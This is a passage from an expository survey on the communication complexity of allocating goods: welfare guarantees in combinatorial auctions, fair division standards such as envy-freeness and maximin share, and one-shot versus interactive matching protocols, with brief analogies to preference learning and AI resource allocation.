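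A simple protocol guarantees 1/√L of the best welfare, where L is the number of items. In each round, everyone still without items names the bundle of remaining items with the highest ratio of value to the square root of its size, and the person with the highest ratio takes his bundle and leaves. With 10,000 items, this guarantees only one percent of the best welfare.

### Valuations with a known shape

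These results depend on valuations in which a bundle of half the items may be worth nothing until one more item raises it to full value. Few people value things this way. Auction theorists have therefore classified valuations by how much items can complement each other.

Apart from additive valuations, the most convenient class is substitutes. A person has substitute valuations if, when some prices rise, he still wants the items he wanted before whose prices did not rise. A pair of shoes violates this, because he may drop both shoes when only the left one's price rises. With substitutes, L prices, one per item, are enough to support the best allocation, and Proposition 12 shows that no protocol can use fewer than L numbers.

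People can also find these prices quickly. An ascending auction takes ten times as many steps to become ten times as accurate. Nisan and Segal describe a faster protocol. The centre announces item prices and a target gain for each person, and anyone who could beat his target at those prices names a bundle that does so. The centre then recalculates the prices and targets by linear programming. The communication required grows polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy, so a result ten times as accurate takes only modestly more communication.

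Submodular valuations are a somewhat larger class than substitutes. They have diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to a bundle than it would add to a smaller part of that bundle. Finding the exact optimum again takes too much communication. Suppose there are 30 items, each bundle of up to 14 is worth a fifteenth per item, and each bundle of 16 or more is worth 1. Each bundle of exactly 15 can then be worth anything from 29/30 to 1 without violating diminishing returns. There are 155 million such bundles, and by Proposition 8 any protocol that always finds the best allocation must communicate at least that many numbers, minus one.

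The disputed values in this example differ by at most a thirtieth, so getting them wrong loses very little welfare. Proposition 9 therefore shows only that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(2L) of the maximum welfare, or 98.3 percent for 30 items, takes about 155 million bits. A greedy protocol guarantees half the maximum using N × L numbers. It goes through the items in a fixed order and gives each one to the person who announces the largest gain from adding it to what they already have.

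The greedy protocol can guarantee only half of the maximum welfare. Suppose person 1 can use only one computing session and values the morning at 1.01 and the afternoon at 1. Person 2 can use only the morning and values it at 1. If the centre allocates the morning first, person 1 gets it, the afternoon is then worth nothing to either person, and welfare is 1.01 instead of 2.

*On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) proved that polynomial communication cannot get arbitrarily close to the best welfare, a question Nisan and Segal had left open. With enough people, guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(2e) of the best welfare, about 82 percent, takes exponential communication. For two people, the threshold is 17/18. The best known protocols with polynomial communication guarantee slightly more than 1 − 1/e, about 63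 percent, so the limit for large groups lies between that and 82 percent.

When L items are identical and people care only how many they get, approximation greatly reduces the communication needed. Finding the exact optimum takes L numbers (Proposition 10). Suppose ten people are dividing a million identical items and each values the whole stock at 1. Each can report how many items he needs to reach 1 percent of his full value, 2 percent and so on. These 100 counts take 20 bits each, or 2,000 bits per person, and by Proposition 11 they guarantee 99 percent of the best welfare. For a fixed number of people and a fixed error, the number of bits grows only with log L. The same method works for Calsamiglia's divisible good, for which the exact optimum takes infinitely many numbers. If valuations satisfy a mild smoothness condition, the centre can cut the good into small units and get as close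 to the best welfare as it likes.

### Weaker assumptions and mixed groups

Subadditive valuations, in which bundles are never worth more together than apart, are a much broader class than valuations with diminishing returns. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) derives a limit for them by taking the all-or-nothing valuations from the proof of Proposition 7 and adding 1 to the value of every bundle except the empty one. Every nonempty bundle is then worth 1 or 2, so the valuations are subadditive. If one division suits everybody, the best welfare is 2N. If no division suits more than one person, the best welfare is at most N + 1, because only one person can get 2 and the others get at most 1 each. A protocol that guarantees more than a fraction (N + 1)/(2N) of the best welfare could distinguish these two cases, so it needs exponential communication when L is much larger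 than N².

For large groups this limit approaches 1/2, which a protocol by Uriel Feige achieves with polynomial communication. Subadditivity raises the guarantee from about 1/√L to 1/2. For two people the trick gives a limit of 3/4, but Ezra and colleagues proved that the limit is 1/2, so the assumption does not improve on the coin toss. Their theorem is informative only for very large numbers of items. It shows that guaranteeing a share of 1/2 + 6/log₂ L takes a lot of communication, but that share exceeds 1 for fewer than 4,096 items and is still 80 percent for a million.

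The class of XOS valuations lies between the submodular and subadditive classes. A person with an XOS valuation has several possible uses for the items. Each use gives every item a fixed value, and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values in its best use. For large groups with XOS valuations, polynomial communication can guarantee 63 percent of the maximum total value, but no more.

All these guarantees require everyone's valuation to belong to the class. In *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) studied the effect of adding people whose valuations are short enough to report in full, such as someone who wants only one particular bundle. A group made up entirely of such people has no communication problem, but when enough of them join a large subadditive group, the best possible guarantee falls from 1/2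 to 1/3. In a large XOS group, it falls from 63 percent to 50 percent.

A simple method guarantees a third of the best possible welfare. The centre finds the best allocation for the newcomers alone, finds one worth at least half the best for the subadditive people alone, and uses whichever is worth more. If the newcomers account for at least a third of the welfare in the best overall allocation, the first allocation achieves at least a third. Otherwise the subadditive people account for more than two thirds, so the second achieves more than a third.

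An example with the items laid out in a grid shows why mixing hurts. Each XOS person wants items only from his own row, and would be satisfied with any of a huge number of small sets of columns. Each newcomer wants one complete column. One small set of columns suits all the XOS people, and if the protocol finds it, nearly all the other columns are free for the newcomers. If it doesn't, satisfying the XOS people breaks up most of the columns the newcomers want. The XOS people never compete with each other for an item, but they have to coordinate on the same set of columns, which takes exponential communication.

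The table gives the results for large groups.

| What the centre knows about valuations | Numbers needed for the exact best | Share that polynomial communication can guarantee | Share that takes exponential communication to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except that more is never worse | at least 2^L − 1 | about 1/√L | about 1/√L |
| Subadditive, plus people with short descriptions | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
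| Subadditive | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS, plus people with short descriptions | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | 63% | 63% |
| Submodular | at least C(L, L/2) − 1 | slightly over 63% | 82% |
| Identical items | at least L | any share below 100% | none |
| Substitutes | L prices | any share below 100% | none |

Limits on who can use each item can also help. Christodoulou and colleagues study cases in which only two people could receive each item, like a machine slot that two neighbours share. These cases can be drawn as a network, with each item as a line between its two possible recipients. If the network is a tree, with no loops, two numbers from each person are enough to find the exact best allocation, even when valuations can take any form. Starting from the outermost people, each reports the best welfare his branch can reach with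 and without the item he shares with the next person in. If the network can have any shape, the best possible guarantee for large numbers of items is again about 1/N.

### What counts as structure in preference learning

A developer who assumes that a reward is linear in known features is doing what an auctioneer does by assuming additive valuations. Suppose K features describe any response (its length, how much it hedges, whether it names a dosage), and person i values response y at

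aᵢ₁f₁(y) + aᵢ₂f₂(y) + … + aᵢ_K f_K(y).

The features f are public and only the weights a are private, so a person's K weights determine their value for every response, including responses nobody has written yet. With 30 features and 8 bits per weight, each person sends 240 bits.

Buchfuhrer (2011), in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects*, proves the corresponding result for a shared choice. If a group must choose k of L projects for everyone, and values are additive, the centre adds up everyone's values for each project and chooses the k projects with the largest totals. Similarly, a developer who wants to maximize welfare needs only the total weight on each feature. Linearity also removes most of the difference between making one decision and keeping a record for all later ones, because the same K numbers can be used for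 both.

The developer can weaken the assumption by degrees. For thirty yes-or-no rules of conduct, additive values take 30 numbers per person. Allowing every pair of rules to interact takes 465, allowing every set of three to interact as well takes 4,525, and allowing any rules to interact takes about a billion. In each case, the developer's assumption replaces information that people would otherwise have to send. A prior about which valuations are likely can also replace some of this information, though for some priors the communication required stays exponential even on average. Generalizing with a neural reward model also requires some assumed structure, but it is hard to say which class of valuations that structure corresponds to, so none of the guarantees in the table automatically applies.

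### When the assumption is false

Suppose everyone values rule A and rule B at 1 each on their own, but at −5 together, because they contradict each other in common situations. A centre that asks about one rule at a time and adds up the answers predicts a value of 2 for the pair and adopts both. More precise answers about single rules would not reveal the mistake. Asking about the pair would, but with thirty rules there are 435 pairs to check, and some conflicts may appear only when three or more rules apply together.

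Guarantees for shared choices are particularly sensitive to assumptions about valuations. For choosing a set of projects with submodular valuations, Dobzinski and Vondrák report a known guarantee of 63 percent of the best possible total value, and prove that beating 75 percent takes exponential communication for large groups. But *Inapproximability of combinatorial public projects* (Schapira and Singer, 2008) shows that even slight relaxations of submodularity rule out any guaranteed share that stays constant as the problem grows. Auctions still have a guarantee of half when valuations are relaxed much further, from submodular to subadditive.

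*When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Vondrák, 2016) examines whether an assumption that nearly holds gives nearly the same guarantee in allocation problems. The question matters partly because valuations estimated from data always contain errors. If every bundle's value is within a few percent of an additive valuation, the centre can ask bidders what each single item is worth, give each item to the highest bidder, and lose only a few percent of the achievable welfare.

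The result changes completely if people also get some fixed value even when they receive nothing. Roughgarden and colleagues call such valuations linear. In their hard case, each of ten people has his own secret tenth of the items, which together are worth 1 to him, and a fixed value of 0.1 whatever he receives. In nearly every bundle the centre could ask about, roughly a tenth of the items belong to any given person's secret set. By changing values by at most 20 percent, Roughgarden and colleagues make the answer for any such bundle depend only on its size, so everyone seems to value all items equally. The best allocation is worth more than 10, but the centre can guarantee only about 2.1 without exponentially many questions. The construction needs well over 10,000 items per person, so it does not apply to small problems.

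This is possible because a single item adds so little to the fixed value that a 20 percent error can hide the item's worth entirely. Ratings of chatbot responses could plausibly have this form if most of a rating reflects the response's basic competence and the features people disagree about add only a little.

The type of question matters too. A centre that names bundles and asks what they are worth fails on the hard case. If it announces prices and asks each person which bundle he would buy, it can get within a few percent of the best outcome, because each person searches his own valuation and names a bundle the centre could not have guessed. Preference labels have the same weakness as questions about value, because the developer chooses the two responses to compare. Anyone who knew what both responses were worth to the annotator could predict the label, so comparisons cannot succeed where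 direct questions about value fail.

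## The communication cost of fair division

An allocation can have the highest possible welfare and still give one person everything, if that person values each item a little more than the others do. Fair division instead requires the allocation to meet a standard for each person separately. Depending on the standard, the communication needed ranges from a few bits per person to as much as maximizing welfare takes in the worst cases.

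### Three standards of fairness

- **Proportionality:** each of the N people receives at least 1/N of what he thinks all the items are worth together.
- **Envy-freeness:** nobody values another person's bundle more than his own.
- **Maximin share:** each person receives at least what he could guarantee himself by dividing the items into N bundles and taking the one he values least.

Suppose two people share three items, and one of them values the items at 5, 4 and 3 and any bundle at the sum of its items' values. Proportionality entitles him to 6, so the first item alone is not enough. It does meet his maximin share, which is 5 because the most even split he can make puts the first item in one bundle and the other two in the second. A division can also be proportional without being envy-free. Suppose one of three people values his own bundle at 4 and the others' bundles at 6 and 2. He has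 a third of the total, as proportionality requires, but he envies the person with the bundle worth 6.

If two people both want a single item, no allocation is proportional or envy-free. A protocol therefore has to find a fair allocation or establish that none exists. Each standard also has approximate versions. For example, an allocation is 90 percent envy-free if everyone values their own bundle at least 90 percent as much as anyone else's.

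### Two people

In *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, Plaut and Roughgarden (2020) determined whether the communication required is polynomial or exponential in L, the number of items, for every combination of standard, valuation class and number of people. The table shows their results for two people next to the welfare limits from the previous section. Each entry is the largest share of the standard achievable with polynomial communication, and any larger share requires exponential communication.

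| Valuations | Envy-freeness, no randomness | Proportionality, no randomness | With random bits | Best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | none | none | envy-freeness in full, proportionality none | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | up to 1/2 | up to 2/3 | both in full | 1/2 |
| Submodular | any share below 1 | in full | both in full | at most 17/18 |

The protocol for exact proportionality with submodular valuations takes only L + 1 numbers and the name of one bundle. Person 1 first looks for a way to split the items into two bundles that are each worth at least half the total to him. If he finds one, he announces it, and person 2 takes whichever bundle she prefers. Because her valuation has diminishing returns, at least one of the bundles is worth half the total or more to her, so she also gets at least half.

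If there is no such split, person 1 accepts exactly one side of every split, and person 2 only needs to learn which side. Person 1 goes through the items in a fixed order and reports how much value each one adds to those before it. Suppose he values item a at 7, b at 3, c at 3, a and b together at 9, a and c at 9, b and c at 4, and all three at 10. He reports 7, 2 and 1. Person 2 estimates the value of a set of items by adding up their reported numbers, so he estimates b and c together at 3, while person 1 values them at 4.

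Because returns diminish, such an estimate never exceeds the true value. The estimates for the two sides of a split add up to the true total, so at least one of them is half the total or more, and person 1 accepts that side. Person 2 can now search all the splits by himself for one that suits them both. If no split does, the remaining number and bundle let him choose the allocation closest to proportional. For 30 items the protocol takes 31 numbers, while finding the allocation with the highest welfare takes about 155 million.

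### Why exact envy-freeness costs more

The same two people may need far more communication to avoid envy. Suppose there are four items, and each person values any single item at 3, any pair at either 5 or 6, and any three or all four items at 6. The items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and in each split, each person values one pair at 6 and the other at 5. Both pairs are worth more than half the value of all four items, so any equal split is proportional. But a person who gets the pair he values at 5 envies the other.

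Someone who gets fewer than two items is also envious. An envy-free allocation must therefore give each person two items, and they must have different favourites in that split. If they have the same favourites in all three splits, no envy-free allocation exists.

There are 2³ = 8 possible lists of favourites, so there are eight profiles in which both people have the same list. If we take person 1's list from one of these profiles and person 2's from another, the two people disagree about some split, so an envy-free allocation exists. The eight profiles are therefore a fooling set, and any protocol needs at least three bits. Thirty items can be split into equal halves in about 78 million ways, and Plaut and Roughgarden use the same argument to show that a protocol without randomness needs at least that many bits.

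The large amount of communication here is needed to prove that no envy-free allocation exists. When one does exist, an oracle can specify it in 30 bits, and each person can check that he doesn't prefer anyone else's bundle to his own.

The hard case with 30 items relies on bundles that differ by one part in 45, so it is no longer hard if people will tolerate slightly more envy than that. Polynomial communication is enough to guarantee any fixed percentage of envy-freeness below 100. However, the upper bound that Plaut and Roughgarden prove for 90 percent envy-freeness grows like L to the power of 81, which is more communication than reporting a whole valuation takes unless there are several hundred items.

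Using randomness is more practical. To check whether two very long lists differ, the two people can agree on a random set of positions, each count the entries of one kind at those positions, and compare whether their counts are odd or even. The results always match if the lists are identical and differ half the time if they are not, so thirty repetitions miss a difference about once in a billion. The two people can then locate a difference by repeatedly halving the lists. The total communication is proportional to L. Plaut and Roughgarden caution that people dividing an inheritance may be wary of randomness, but an error this rare hardly matters when a computer schedules jobs.

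### Why a third person makes it harder

With three or more people, deciding whether a proportional or envy-free allocation exists always takes exponential communication. This holds even when valuations are submodular, the protocol can use randomness, and the allocation only has to meet a fixed fraction of either standard, even one percent.

The protocols above rely on an advantage of having only two people. Whatever one person does not get, the other does, so a person who would envy the other for having a bundle is content to have that bundle himself. If each prefers the other's bundle, they can swap. Plaut and Roughgarden's proof shows how adding a third person removes this advantage.

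Suppose there are 30 ordinary items and one special item, which is the only thing person 3 wants. He must receive it, or he will envy whoever does. Persons 1 and 2 each value the special item at 15. They value a bundle of up to 14 ordinary items at 1 per item, a bundle of 16 or more at 15, and each bundle of exactly 15 at either 15 or 14.5. To avoid envying person 3, each needs a bundle worth 15, so each must get 15 ordinary items that they value at 15. But a person may now value both halves of a split at only 14.5, so swapping the halves no longer helps. The two people have to find a split that both accept among 155 million possibilities, and computer scientists have proved that this kind of search takes a lot of communication even with random bits. Person 3 sends no messages, and everyone already knows what he wants. He makes the problem harder only because the others compare their bundles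 with his.

The same difficulty arises with proportionality for two people with unrestricted valuations. One of them might value each half of the items at 0 and all of them at 1, so neither half would give him a proportional share. He would not envy the other person, though, which is why random bits help with envy-freeness and not with proportionality. For any fixed fraction, deciding whether two people with unrestricted valuations can both get that fraction of their maximin share also takes exponential communication. With submodular valuations, deciding whether both can get their full maximin share does too.

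### Dividing a cake

People need to communicate much less when they divide something continuous, such as land or time, and value each piece at the sum of its parts. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Nisan, 2017) models the "cake" as a line of length 1 that is worth 1 to everyone, and allows a small error ε. For any fixed number of people, a fixed number of rounds with about log(1/ε) bits each is enough for a proportional or envy-free division. No protocol for proportional division can do substantially better.

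Eight bits can be enough to divide a cake almost equally between two people if neither values any stretch of it at more than twice its length. Person 1 uses seven bits to say which of 128 equal intervals contains the point that halves the cake's value for him. The centre cuts in the middle of that interval, and person 2 uses one bit to choose a side. Person 1 gets the other side, which he values within one percentage point of half the cake.

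The problem needs some limit on how concentrated value can be. Without one, everything a person values might lie in an arbitrarily short stretch of the cake, and no finite protocol can guarantee two people even a sixth of the cake each. The number of cuts needs a limit too, or the problem becomes trivial. Cutting the cake into about 10,000 crumbs and handing them out at random gives everyone nearly equal value with high probability, without any communication.

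Stricter standards can require more communication. In a perfect division, everybody thinks all the pieces are equal. Two people can find one by exchanging about log²(1/ε) bits, but not in a fixed number of short rounds. For three or more people, Brânzei and Nisan knew of no efficient protocol, though they could not prove that none exists.

In cake cutting, unlike in the previous cases, the cake is divisible and values are additive. Results for indivisible items show that much of the reduction in communication comes from additivity.

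### Standards that need few questions

Researchers have also weakened envy-freeness so that a fair allocation of indivisible items always exists. Under envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), a person may envy another only if removing some one item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) requires that the envy end no matter which item is removed. Suppose someone values his own bundle at 4 and the two items in another person's bundle at 5 and 3. EF1 allows his envy because removing the item worth 5 leaves a bundle worth only 3, but EFX doesn't, because removing the item worth 3 leaves a bundle worth 5.

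*Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2021) shows that two people can reach EF1 with a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, L, even when valuations are unrestricted. The centre lines up the items and asks person 1 the value of each side of a possible cut. It halves the range of possible cuts each time until it finds one that leaves person 1 at most one item short whichever side he gets. Person 2 then chooses a side. For 1,400 items this takes about 26 questions. Exact envy-freeness and EFX take at least on the order of L questions with additive values, and exponentially many with unrestricted ones. One reason for the gap is that two people always have exponentially many EF1 allocations, but may have only two that satisfy EFX.

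These lower bounds apply only to protocols that ask what bundles are worth. In *Low communication protocols for fair allocation of indivisible goods*, Feige (2024) counts the bits needed when protocols can ask any kind of question and values are additive. If N people take turns picking from L items, the result is EF1 and each person communicates (L/N) × log₂ L bits. Oh and colleagues mention ten siblings who valued about 1,400 items one by one in a spreadsheet, and picking in turn would have taken each of them roughly 1,500 bits. Feige's randomized protocols need only about log L bits per person to bring everyone within one item of a proportional share and guarantee slightly more than half the maximin share.

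Guaranteeing everyone the full maximin share can take far more communication. For two people with additive values, it takes a number of bits proportional to L, about as many as describing a valuation in which every item has one of two values. Small changes in valuations can also increase the number of bits needed. If every item is worth either 1 or 0, about log(L/N) bits per person are enough, but if the worthless items are instead worth 1/L each, everyone needs at least on the order of L/N bits.

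*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows only questions about which of two options a person prefers, the kind that annotators of AI responses answer. For N people with additive values over L items, about N⁴ × log L comparisons are enough to bring everyone within one item of a proportional share and to half the maximin share. When a few people divide very many items, this takes fewer comparisons than having everyone rank the items. For ten people and 1,400 items, N⁴ × log₂ L is about 105,000, not much less than the roughly 126,000 comparisons needed for all ten rankings.

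Two papers from 2026 study what rankings alone can guarantee when values are additive. According to *Approximate-EFX Allocations with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2026), rankings are enough for EF1 but guarantee only 1/(L − N) of EFX. To guarantee a constant fraction of EFX, the centre must also ask each person for the values of some items. When there are few people, the number of these questions grows only as a power of log L.

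In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) use rankings to guarantee each person 21 percent of the maximin share when there are ten people, and about 10 percent when there are a thousand. No method based on rankings alone can guarantee more than 34 percent for ten people or 13 percent for a thousand. The centre can guarantee everyone a quarter, however many people there are, if it also knows how many of each person's N favourite items are worth less than a certain fraction of his maximin share, where N is the number of people. A thousand honest people could report these counts in ten bits each. When people might lie about their counts, the guarantee that Babaioff and colleagues prove falls slowly as N grows.

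### Fairness against efficiency

Whether fairness takes less communication than efficiency depends on the case. For two people with submodular valuations, exact proportionality takes far less communication than exact efficiency. With three, a simple greedy protocol still guarantees half the maximum welfare, but deciding whether everyone can have even one percent of a proportional share takes exponential communication. Welfare is easier to approximate because one person's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas a fair allocation must satisfy everyone at once. An allocation with the highest welfare also always exists, but a fair one may not, so a protocol for fairness must be able to establish that there is none.

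The weaker standards can be met with little communication partly because they require little of an allocation. Suppose person 1 values item x at 0 and item y at 10, and person 2 values x at 10 and y at 0. Giving x to person 1 and y to person 2 satisfies EF1, EFX and the maximin share, even though welfare is 0 and swapping the items would raise it to 20. The protocols described here need not choose this allocation, but the standards allow it.

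### When an AI system has to divide things

An AI system that allocates computing time has a fair-division problem. If users value each extra hour independently of the others, the low-communication protocols apply. If jobs need several machines at once, valuations are no longer additive, and with three or more users, deciding whether a proportional or envy-free schedule exists can take exponential communication. Allocating hospital appointments is easier when each patient wants only one. Feige shows that everyone can then be guaranteed their maximin share with a constant average number of bits per person. However, this guarantees each of N patients only one of their N favourite slots, which is a weak guarantee when N is 200.

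Dividing public money among districts is also fair division, but choosing a park that everyone will use is not, because there are no separate bundles to compare. Choosing an AI system's shared policy is not fair division either. Everyone receives the same policy, so even a terrible one is envy-free. Whether training serves some groups worse than others is a different question. There is also nothing to divide when a chatbot answers each user separately, unless computing time is so scarce that a longer answer for one user means a shorter one for another.

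In practice, items and people often arrive over time, but the protocols above assume that all are present at the start. *Fair Division* (Walsh, 2020) gives the example of a donated kidney, which doctors must allocate within hours without knowing which kidneys or patients will come next. Walsh also reports a proof that no method of allocating items as they arrive can guarantee both Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness, even if people judge envy by what they expect to receive before any random draw.

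## One-shot reports against repeated exchange

Most of the lower bounds so far count everything people send, whenever they send it. Dobzinski and colleagues asked how much worse a centre does if everybody must report at once, as their version of Hayek's comparison between planners and markets. They proved that one-shot protocols need exponentially longer messages than interactive ones, both for matching people to single goods and for allocating bundles.

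### One message each

The matching problem has N people and N goods. Each person wants only one good and would be happy with any on a private list. Welfare is the number of people who get a good from their list. These preferences are simple, since N yes-or-no answers describe each person's completely. With a million people, that is a million bits per person, while naming a single good takes only 20 bits.

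If everyone follows a fixed rule, such as naming the alphabetically first good on their list, a million people might all name good A. They might all want only A and B, or each might want A and one other good that nobody else wants. In the second case, the centre could serve everyone if it knew who wanted what, but it receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which case it faces.

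Every fixed rule has a fooling instance of this kind. With 20-bit messages, Dobzinski and colleagues start from a case in which everyone wants the same 60 goods, so the centre can serve at most 60 people. There are only about a million possible messages but vastly more possible lists of 60 goods, so a typical message fits an enormous number of lists. Almost everyone the centre fails to serve could have sent the same message with other lists that omit the good he received, and together those lists cover at least a quarter of all goods. People can therefore be given new lists that leave every message unchanged but would let 250,000 of them each receive a different good they want. Because the messages are the same, the centre gives each person the same good as before and still serves at most 60 people. In general, a fixed rule with b bits per person cannot guarantee more than (8b + 4·log₂ N)/N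 of the best matching, which is 0.024 percent here.

It helps if each person names a random good from their list. The centre then serves, on average, about 1/√N of the largest number of people it could serve, ignoring constants. One-shot protocols with short messages can't do much better, because people don't know which of their goods are popular. In the hard case for a million people, there are 2,000 popular goods, and each person wants 1,000 of them plus one good from outside that group. The centre could serve about 630,000 people, nearly all of them with their unpopular good. But only about one person in 1,001 names that good, so the centre serves about 1,000 people that way and at most 2,000 more with popular goods. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any fixed share of the best matching takes at least nearly √N bits per person, which is about 1,000 bits here.

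A second round almost completely solves this case. About 500 people name each of the 2,000 popular goods in the first round, so all of those goods are taken when it ends. Each person still waiting then has at most one available good left on his list, and names it. Forty bits per person are enough because people learn from the first 20 what the others wanted, which nobody could have worked out from his own list.

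### A fast auction

For lists of any kind, Dobzinski and colleagues use an auction in which each good is worth 1 to anyone who wants it and all prices start at 0. In each round, everyone without a good names at random one of the cheapest goods on their list, ignoring any priced at 1 or more. Each named good goes to one of the people who named it, and its price rises by ε. Anyone who held it before loses it and has to look again.

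In the classic version people bid one at a time, which can take about N/ε steps. Letting everyone bid at once is faster only if they don't all bid on the same good, and having each person choose at random among his cheapest goods spreads them out. While someone has no good, others may take at least half of his cheapest goods before his turn, but this can happen only log₂ N times at each price. Otherwise he has at least an even chance of getting the good he names and raising its price, and no price can rise more than 1/ε times. After on the order of log N/ε² rounds, nearly everyone holds a good or finds everything on his list too expensive, and the matching is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best. Dobzinski and colleagues know of no other setting in which natural market dynamics provably settle in fewer rounds than there are people.

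The saving is exponential in very large markets but can be modest at realistic sizes. For a million people and ε = 0.1, the auction as stated runs for 4,000 rounds, in which a person sends up to 80,000 bits, a twelfth of the full list. With ε = 0.01, it runs for 400,000 rounds and a person sends up to eight million bits, so it would take fewer bits for everyone to send the full list at the start.

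The auction assumes that people like all the goods on their list equally. *Scalable Auction Algorithms for Bipartite Maximum Matching Problems* (Liu, Ke and Khuller, 2023) presents a similar auction for people who value some goods more than others. Its messages are of order log² N bits, and the number of rounds still grows only with log N.

### The value of each extra round

In a simpler protocol, a few rounds improve the matching quickly. In each of k rounds, everyone without a good names a random available good from their list, and the centre assigns the named goods. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that this achieves about 1/N^(1/(k+1)) of the best matching. Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah (2026), in *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries*, calculated how many goods people must name per round to guarantee a fixed share of the best matching instead. Their protocols use demand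 queries, in which the centre gives a person an ordering of the goods and the person names the first one they want.

The table applies both results to a million people who could all be served, ignoring constants.

| Rounds | People served if each names one good per round | Goods each must name per round for a fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 (the whole list) |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 to 500 |
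| 5 | 100,000 | 3 or fewer |

To show why two rounds are not enough, Mehra and colleagues construct a case in which two groups of popular goods hide the useful ones. With a million people, everyone wants each of about 32,000 goods, about 1,000 people want each of another 32,000, and on average one person wants each of the rest. The first round mostly uncovers the first group, and the second round the second. Most people can be matched only to goods in the third group, few of which are uncovered in two rounds. They conclude that two rounds of one query per person cannot guarantee more than about a sixteenth of the best matching. Their improved analysis of the simple protocol shows that it guarantees about a fiftieth, again ignoring constants.

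*Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (Alon, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) gave the first lower bound for more than one round, showing that reaching a fixed share of the maximum welfare with short messages takes at least order log log N rounds. Braverman and Oshman raised the bound to order log N / log log N in *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness*, and Mehra and colleagues proved that this many rounds of demand queries are also enough. For a million people, the expression comes to about 5. If the people and the centre must follow fixed rules without randomness, the number of rounds rises to roughly √N, or about a thousand.

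In some markets both sides can send messages, as applicants and colleges can in admissions. Assadi, Kol and Zhang (2022), in *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets*, proved that even then, if the messages are short, the exchange takes at least order log log N rounds.

*Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* (Blikstad, van den Brand and colleagues, 2022) shows that two parties who hold all the lists between them can find the exact best matching with about N bits in total, up to logarithmic factors, if they may exchange any number of messages. No comparable method using demand queries is known.

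### When people want bundles

In the matching problem, a planner who may ask only once can still ask for each person's whole list, but a full valuation over bundles of L items is too long to report. For XOS valuations, in which a person has several possible uses for the items, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that a one-shot protocol needs exponentially long messages to guarantee more than about 1/L^(1/4) of the best welfare. Their one-shot protocol guarantees about 1/L^(1/3). With 10,000 items and short messages, the best one-shot guarantee is therefore between about 5 and 10 percent of the best welfare, ignoring constants and logarithms, while interactive protocols can reach 63 percent.

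The hard case resembles the one with popular goods. There are 1,000 people and 11,000 items, of which 1,000 are contested. Each person has a huge list of ten-item bundles, and his value for the items he receives is the largest number that belong to any one bundle on the list. Nearly all of his bundles consist mostly of contested items, but one special bundle contains none. If each person received as much as possible of his special bundle, welfare would be about 6,300, whereas the contested items can add at most 1,000. But a person can't tell which of his bundles is the special one, because he doesn't know what the others want. To be sure of reporting it to the centre, he would have to describe nearly the whole list.

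Here too, a second round would help a great deal. If each person first named one of their bundles at random, each contested item would come up about nine times, and most other items would not come up at all. In the second round, each person could then name their bundle that avoids the contested items.

Combinatorial auctions are a harder case. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) proves that with k rounds of polynomial-length messages, the centre cannot get closer to the best welfare than a factor of about L^(1/(2k+1))/k. A guarantee that does not shrink quickly as L grows therefore needs at least order log L / log log L rounds. Strictly, the bound applies to estimating the best achievable welfare. But a protocol that finds a good allocation can also estimate welfare by adding one round in which people report what their bundles are worth to them, so the bound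 carries over to finding allocations with one round fewer. Dobzinski and colleagues have a protocol that comes within a factor of about k·L^(1/(k+1)) in k rounds, so the number of rounds needed is known fairly precisely.

### When one message is enough

These gaps do not appear in every allocation problem. *On Simultaneous Two-player Combinatorial Auctions* (Braverman, Mao and Weinberg, 2017) studies two people with XOS valuations in which an item is worth either 1 or 0 in each use. A randomized one-shot protocol achieves three quarters of the best welfare on average, and no interactive protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee more.

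Estimating the best achievable welfare is harder in this case. No one-shot protocol with polynomial communication can reliably estimate it to better than about 74 percent. Braverman and colleagues explain the difference with a simple example. Suppose two people each value the whole collection at somewhere between 1 and 100. Giving everything to one of them by coin toss achieves at least half of the best welfare on average, but the centre can't tell where the best welfare lies between 1 and 200. A centre that asks only once may therefore choose a good allocation without knowing how good it is.

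A good prior can also replace interaction. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a result for people whose subadditive valuations are drawn independently from distributions that everyone knows. Each person can then work out a single bid for each item, and giving every item to its highest bidder achieves half of the best possible welfare on average. In the hard cases, by contrast, people's lists are correlated. An item is contested when many people want it, and a person can't tell from their own list which items those are.

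People need to hear something about the others before they speak, but they don't need to speak twice. Assadi describes a protocol by Dütting and Kesselheim for subadditive valuations in which people speak in turn, each exactly once, after hearing everyone before them. It guarantees a share of about 1/log L with polynomial communication.

### Announcing an answer the centre already has

The opposite problem is how much a centre must announce to coordinate people whose preferences it already knows. *Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) considers N people who choose among L kinds of goods, each in limited supply. The centre broadcasts one message to everybody, and each person then picks a good using only that message and their own preferences.

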